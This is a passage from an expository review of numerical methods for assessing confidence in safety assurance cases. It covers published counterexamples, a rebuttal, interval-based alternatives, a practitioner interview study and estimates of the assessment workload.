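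They therefore reproduced each published example where they could, then altered it to see whether the result still made sense. They kept the original formulas and weights as far as possible, so that defenders couldn't blame implausible results on the choice of inputs. Nine of the twelve methods gave implausible results. They could not test the other three this way, because two papers had no example to reproduce and the third paper's example was too unclear to alter. One of these three was the method of Guiochet and colleagues. As an earlier example showed, adding a fully convincing argument can lower confidence from 1 to 0.55 in that method.

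### Three implausible results

A method by Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues gives the evidence on each hazard a score for sufficiency, a score for insufficiency and a remainder for uncertainty, then averages the scores over all the hazards. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards and got an overall sufficiency of 0.801. They then supposed that someone had entered the wrong premises into a theorem prover, so that the proof for one hazard didn't show what it was meant to show. The sufficiency for that hazard fell from 0.80 to 0.05, but the overall figure barely moved:

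(19 × 0.80 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765

The 0.815 is for a hazard with a different kind of evidence. Ayoub and colleagues set no exact standard for acceptance, but they rejected an argument whose uncertainty was high compared with its sufficiency. Here the uncertainty is only 0.096, so the case would pass with almost no support for its claim about one hazard. Six of the twelve methods let strong evidence hide a gap or a contrary result in this way. In another of the six, when engineers observe that a critical aircraft sensor fails more often than its limit allows, the most probable level of confidence falls only from "high" to "medium".

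Averages also depend on how finely someone divides the argument. Suppose a claim has two subclaims with confidences of 0.95 and 0.50, which average 0.725. If the developers split the stronger one into ten narrower subclaims, each at 0.95, the average rises to (10 × 0.95 + 0.50) / 11 = 0.909, even though the system and the evidence are the same.

Graydon and Holloway found this sensitivity in three methods. In Ayoub and colleagues' method, they merge nineteen of the 21 hazards into one and report that the sufficiency falls from 0.765 to 0.079. The second figure seems to be a mistake, because it matches the sum of the three remaining values divided by 21, and dividing by 3 gives 0.555. That is still a large change for a mere relabelling, but the uncertainty would be only about 0.075, so the method would probably still accept the argument, contrary to what Graydon and Holloway say.

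Confidence in the hazard list can have surprisingly little effect on confidence in the system's safety. In a Bayesian network that Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng published in 2012, 85% confidence that the list is complete leads to 89.5% confidence that the system is safe. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the 85% to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%.

The published figures lie on a straight line, 0.864 + 0.036 × c, where c is the confidence that the list is complete. The network therefore gives the system about an 86% chance of being safe even if the list is incomplete. Few assessors would accept that assumption if they saw it stated directly, but they could easily miss it in a set of probability tables.

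Graydon and Holloway object that nobody has shown that typical analysts get trustworthy results from these methods, though they do not claim that probability theory is at fault. They found only two empirical tests. In one, 31 master's students judged small example arguments, and their answers differed from the method's by roughly one step on the rating scale, about as much as one student's two judgments of the same conclusion differed. But the researchers used the same answers to tune the method and to test it. In the other, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed after a presentation that a method would make assessments more accurate, which measures their opinion of the method rather than its accuracy.

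They suggest three better tests: whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system give similar results, and whether systems given low confidence scores have more accidents. The last test would take a long time, since accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential. Until such evidence exists, they see no justification for relying on any of these methods to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

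### Checking the logic before the numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby maintain that the method in their 2025 report is not susceptible to these counterexamples. Their main defence is that assessors calculate confidence only after they have checked the logic and dealt with every defeater. They say that most other methods rely partly on the calculation to check the argument.

This answers the cases of hidden evidence in which the assessors know what is wrong. A proof from the wrong premises or a failing sensor gives them a sustained defeater, so they stop and never compute an average. The logical check should also catch one of Graydon and Holloway's stranger examples, in which a checklist for judging a hazard log includes whether there is "information on the competency of the personnel". Two engineers with a long record of incompetence could earn top marks because the record is information, but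 the existence of information about competence doesn't imply competence.

The check helps less when a weakness is a matter of degree. Suppose nineteen subclaims have a confidence of 0.99 and one has 0.60, because the engineers have little evidence for it but know of no specific fault. The equal-weight average is 0.97. Bloomfield and Rushby would presumably reply that evidence this weak should not have passed the earlier stages. In that case, the protection comes from the minimum standard for evidence, which the assessors still have to choose.

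Nor does logic settle how finely to divide an argument, since the two-part and eleven-part versions can both be sound. Here the defence has to come from the weights. Bloomfield and Rushby's weighted average gives each part a weight equal to its share of the risk. If the two original subclaims each cover half the risk, each of the ten narrower ones gets a weight of 0.05, and the result is the same as before:

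10 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.725

Graydon and Holloway used equal weights because the papers did so in all their examples over hazards, without explaining how to choose others.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, the completeness of the hazard list would be a sideclaim. Assessors with 0.1% confidence that the list is complete could not accept the argument as sound. Smaller doubts also lower the result, because the method multiplies confidence in the rest of the step by confidence in the sideclaim. If the rest of the step gives 0.90, reducing confidence in the list's completeness from 99% to 85% lowers the result from 0.891 to 0.765. In the 2012 network, the same change lowers the result by half a percentage point.

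Bloomfield and Rushby also dispute the idea that words are safer than numbers. They cite the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, where officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. They find numbers particularly useful for deciding how much assurance each part of a system needs. Aviation standards, for example, put software into five levels and let developers do less assurance work for the lower ones. An estimate of confidence helps developers justify the work they omit.

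### Intervals on the same cases

Intervals deal well with the hidden weak subclaim. If all twenty subclaims are necessary, their conjunction cannot be more probable than the weakest of them, which is the upper Fréchet bound. The table compares that approach with an equal-weight average. The inputs are precise, so all the width comes from unknown dependence:

| Subclaims, all necessary | Average | Interval for the conjunction |
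|---|---|---|
| Nineteen at 0.99 and one at 0.05 | 0.943 | 0 to 0.05 |
| One at 0.95 and one at 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.45 to 0.50 |
| Ten at 0.95 and one at 0.50 | 0.909 | 0 to 0.50 |
| Ten at 0.995 and one at 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 to 0.50 |

The upper limit of 0.05 applies to a claim such as "all the identified hazards are under control", because that claim is the conjunction. As with the shutdown system, the limit does not apply to "the system is safe", whose interval is 0 to 1 unless the assessors judge how likely the system is to be safe if the argument fails. A regulator who saw only that interval could not tell a known weakness from a lack of evidence.

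Intervals also give a sensible result for the untrustworthy hazard list. Suppose the system has a 90% chance of being safe if the list is complete, and nobody has estimated the chance if it is incomplete. With 85% confidence in the list, the interval for safety is 0.765 to 0.915. With 0.1% confidence, it is about 0.001 to 0.9999, so assessors who distrust the list this much can conclude almost nothing about safety.

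They do much worse when someone divides the argument more finely. In the table, splitting the subclaim at 0.95 into ten lowers the interval's lower bound from 0.45 to 0, whereas the same split raised the average. The remedy, as before, is to give each part 0.995. But an expert who answers ten separate questions may well say 0.95 each time, because 0.995 is hard to justify for any one. Asking the expert to judge the whole group as well would expose the inconsistency.

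Graydon and Holloway's example of 21 hazards shows how quickly the interval becomes too wide to use. Reading their scores as belief and disbelief gives intervals of 0.80 to 0.90 for twenty hazards and 0.815 to 0.889 for the twenty-first. The probability that all 21 are under control is between 0 and 0.889 before anything goes wrong with the proof, and between 0 and 0.10 afterwards. The fault shows in the upper end, but the lower end is zero both times, so a regulator who looks only at the lower end would miss it. If the developers had treated nineteen of the hazards as one, with the same interval of 0.80 to 0.90, the lower end for the original case would have been 0.415.

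Graydon and Holloway make a similar complaint about a method by Cyra and Górski that multiplies beliefs. In one example with twenty hazards, the assessors are certain that four are under control, have very high confidence that thirteen are, and have high confidence that three are, yet the method gives "very low confidence" in safety. It gives the same result when the assessors are certain about nineteen hazards but have almost no evidence about the other. A regulator whose standard is strict enough to reject the second system would therefore also reject the first. Interval methods share this problem if the regulator's standard uses only the lower probability.

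A correct interval can be too wide to be useful. One of the twelve methods assesses how often a system fails separately from how severe its failures are. Graydon and Holloway describe two systems with the same four failure frequencies and severities, but in one the most frequent failure is the mildest and in the other it is the worst. The method cannot distinguish them. Multiplying each frequency by its severity and adding the results gives a risk of about 1 for the better system and about 1,000,000 for the worse. These are the lowest and highest totals that any pairing allows, so an interval analysis that ignored the pairing would give a range of 1 to 1,000,000. That range is less misleading than a single wrong number, but its main use is to show engineers that they need to find out which failures are severe.

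### What practitioners use

Practitioners rarely use numerical methods. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, which are safety cases that may also cover other qualities, such as security. The participants averaged 16 years' experience in assurance, and nearly half had worked on cases for the car industry. Two analysts independently labelled the topics in each transcript, then discussed their differences. Their agreement on the detailed labels rose from 57% before the discussion to 97% after it.

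All 19 participants used some form of review, 12 used defeaters and nine used checklists. Only two had used a quantitative method on a real system. Thirteen viewed such methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Some thought that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because people who trust numbers elsewhere in engineering would trust this one too. Another participant imagined telling a regulator that they were 86% confident that a system wouldn't hurt anyone, and then having to prove that figure.

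Eleven of the 13 critics knew of quantitative methods but had never applied one to a real system. Of the two people who had, one was positive and the other's view was unclear. The study is therefore better evidence of why practitioners avoid these methods than of how well the methods work. The researchers also recruited through their own professional contacts, so the proportions may not hold for the field as a whole.

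The participants also had doubts about the alternatives. One thought colleagues relied too heavily on peer review. Another said their company had produced a safety case for every release of a product, and found about 25 new problems when it first looked for defeaters, around 12 of which were hard to fix. But participants didn't know when to stop looking for defeaters, which is a version of the difficulty that Goodenough and colleagues conceded.

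Fourteen participants used the results of confidence assessments to communicate with others, while only six used them to support a decision to deploy. Intervals help most when someone has to compare confidence with a standard. If the main purpose is instead to explain the state of a case to managers, a list of its weakest points may be more useful than a lower and an upper probability. Ten participants found even a single figure hard to interpret.

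### The number of judgements

The most common objection, from 13 of the 19 participants, was the extra work. Graydon and Holloway had raised the same concern. One method they examined needs at least 51 diagram elements for each piece of evidence, and another needs nine probabilities and a table for every reasoning step.

Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimated the work by counting the decisions a user has to make. They based their model on six published arguments with between 261 and 503 nodes. They then compared a Bayesian network method by Hobbs and Lloyd, the belief-function method of Idmessaoud and colleagues, and Certus, a language of their own for describing belief in words. For an argument with about 357 nodes, they got:

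| Method | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case | Decisions, worst case | Hours, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 480 | 14 | 971 | 18 |
| Belief functions | 735 | 26 | 1,716 | 34 |
| Certus | 390 | 13 | 10,141 | 270 |

In the average case, the user accepts sensible defaults for four out of five reasoning steps and sets the rest by hand, and in the worst case the user sets them all. Certus could require much more work in the worst case because it has nine levels of belief, and a user could in principle write a separate rule for every combination. A claim with two subclaims has 81 combinations, and one with three has 729.

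The average-case estimate uses a more favorable assumption for Certus than for the other methods. For the steps that users set by hand, Diemert and Weber keep the worst-case number of decisions for the Bayesian network and belief functions. For Certus, they assume only one decision per subclaim, since users can write short expressions instead of full tables. If users needed the full tables for one step in five, the average would rise from 390 decisions to about 2,300, and the time from 13 hours to about 29. The ranking of the methods depends on users writing short expressions, which may well be realistic.

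The times are even rougher, because Diemert and Weber chose them by intuition, allowing five minutes for each decision about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about a reasoning step. Belief functions take longest mainly because the user gives two answers for each piece of evidence, a verdict and a degree of confidence, and each answer is counted as five minutes. If both answers together took five minutes, the total would be about 15 hours instead of 26.

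A simple interval method would take a similar amount of work. With about 132 pieces of evidence and 226 claims, the user would give two endpoints for each piece of evidence and say for each claim whether all its subclaims are needed or one is enough. That makes 490 decisions. On Diemert and Weber's timings it would take about 24 hours, or 13 if giving both endpoints took five minutes in total. The user wouldn't have to judge dependence, because the Fréchet bounds don't require it, but the intervals would be wide. Narrowing them would take more judgements, which would probably be harder.

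If these estimates are even roughly right, the work would take a few days, which seems small compared with the effort of building and testing a critical system. The estimates don't include the time spent on disagreements between experts or on defending each number to a regulator.

### Three values or nine levels

People who think that numbers mislead can use a cruder scale, such as the "true", "false" and "uncertain" of Hafver and colleagues' three-valued logic. In the hazard list example, the step from "all the identified hazards are under control" to "the system is safe" is justified only if the list is complete. If the assessors can't establish that, they label both the justification and the claim that the system is safe "uncertain", instead of giving a figure such as 86.4% that could be falsely reassuring.

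But the label would be the same whether the assessors had 0.1% or 85% confidence in the list, so they couldn't tell from it how much work remained. Doubts also disappear when claims are good enough to count as true. Twenty necessary premises might each carry a doubt of 0.01, which could add up to 0.20, yet under the logic they would all count as true, and so would the conclusion. A regulator also can't compare "uncertain" with a threshold based on gains and losses.

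Certus, which Diemert and Weber introduced in 2025, has a finer scale, with nine levels from "reject" through "uncertain" to "certain". Each level is a fuzzy set, which allows partial membership, so a degree of belief might belong mostly to "high" and slightly to "very high". Users write rules for combining the levels. For the shutdown system, a rule might say that belief in the software is "very high" if belief in the proof is "certain" and belief in the tests is at least "high", and "uncertain" otherwise. A reviewer can read and dispute that rule much more easily than a table of probabilities.

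Certus also has ready-made rules. One takes the lowest level among the subclaims, so one subclaim at "reject" and nineteen at "very high" give "reject". Another takes roughly the average, which could again hide the weak claim. The lowest-level rule gives the same answer however finely the developers divide a claim, provided that each part keeps the same level, because it ignores the number of claims, as the qualitative belief functions described earlier do. On a numerical scale, taking the lowest value amounts to reporting only the upper Fréchet bound.

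Counting defeaters is simpler than either approach. Diemert and colleagues describe a proposal by Goodenough and colleagues to report how many known defeaters the developers have resolved, such as 19 out of 20. This avoids judging probabilities, but the count is the same whether the remaining defeater is a missing signature or a fault that could destroy the plant. Developers could also improve the ratio by adding trivial defeaters and resolving them.
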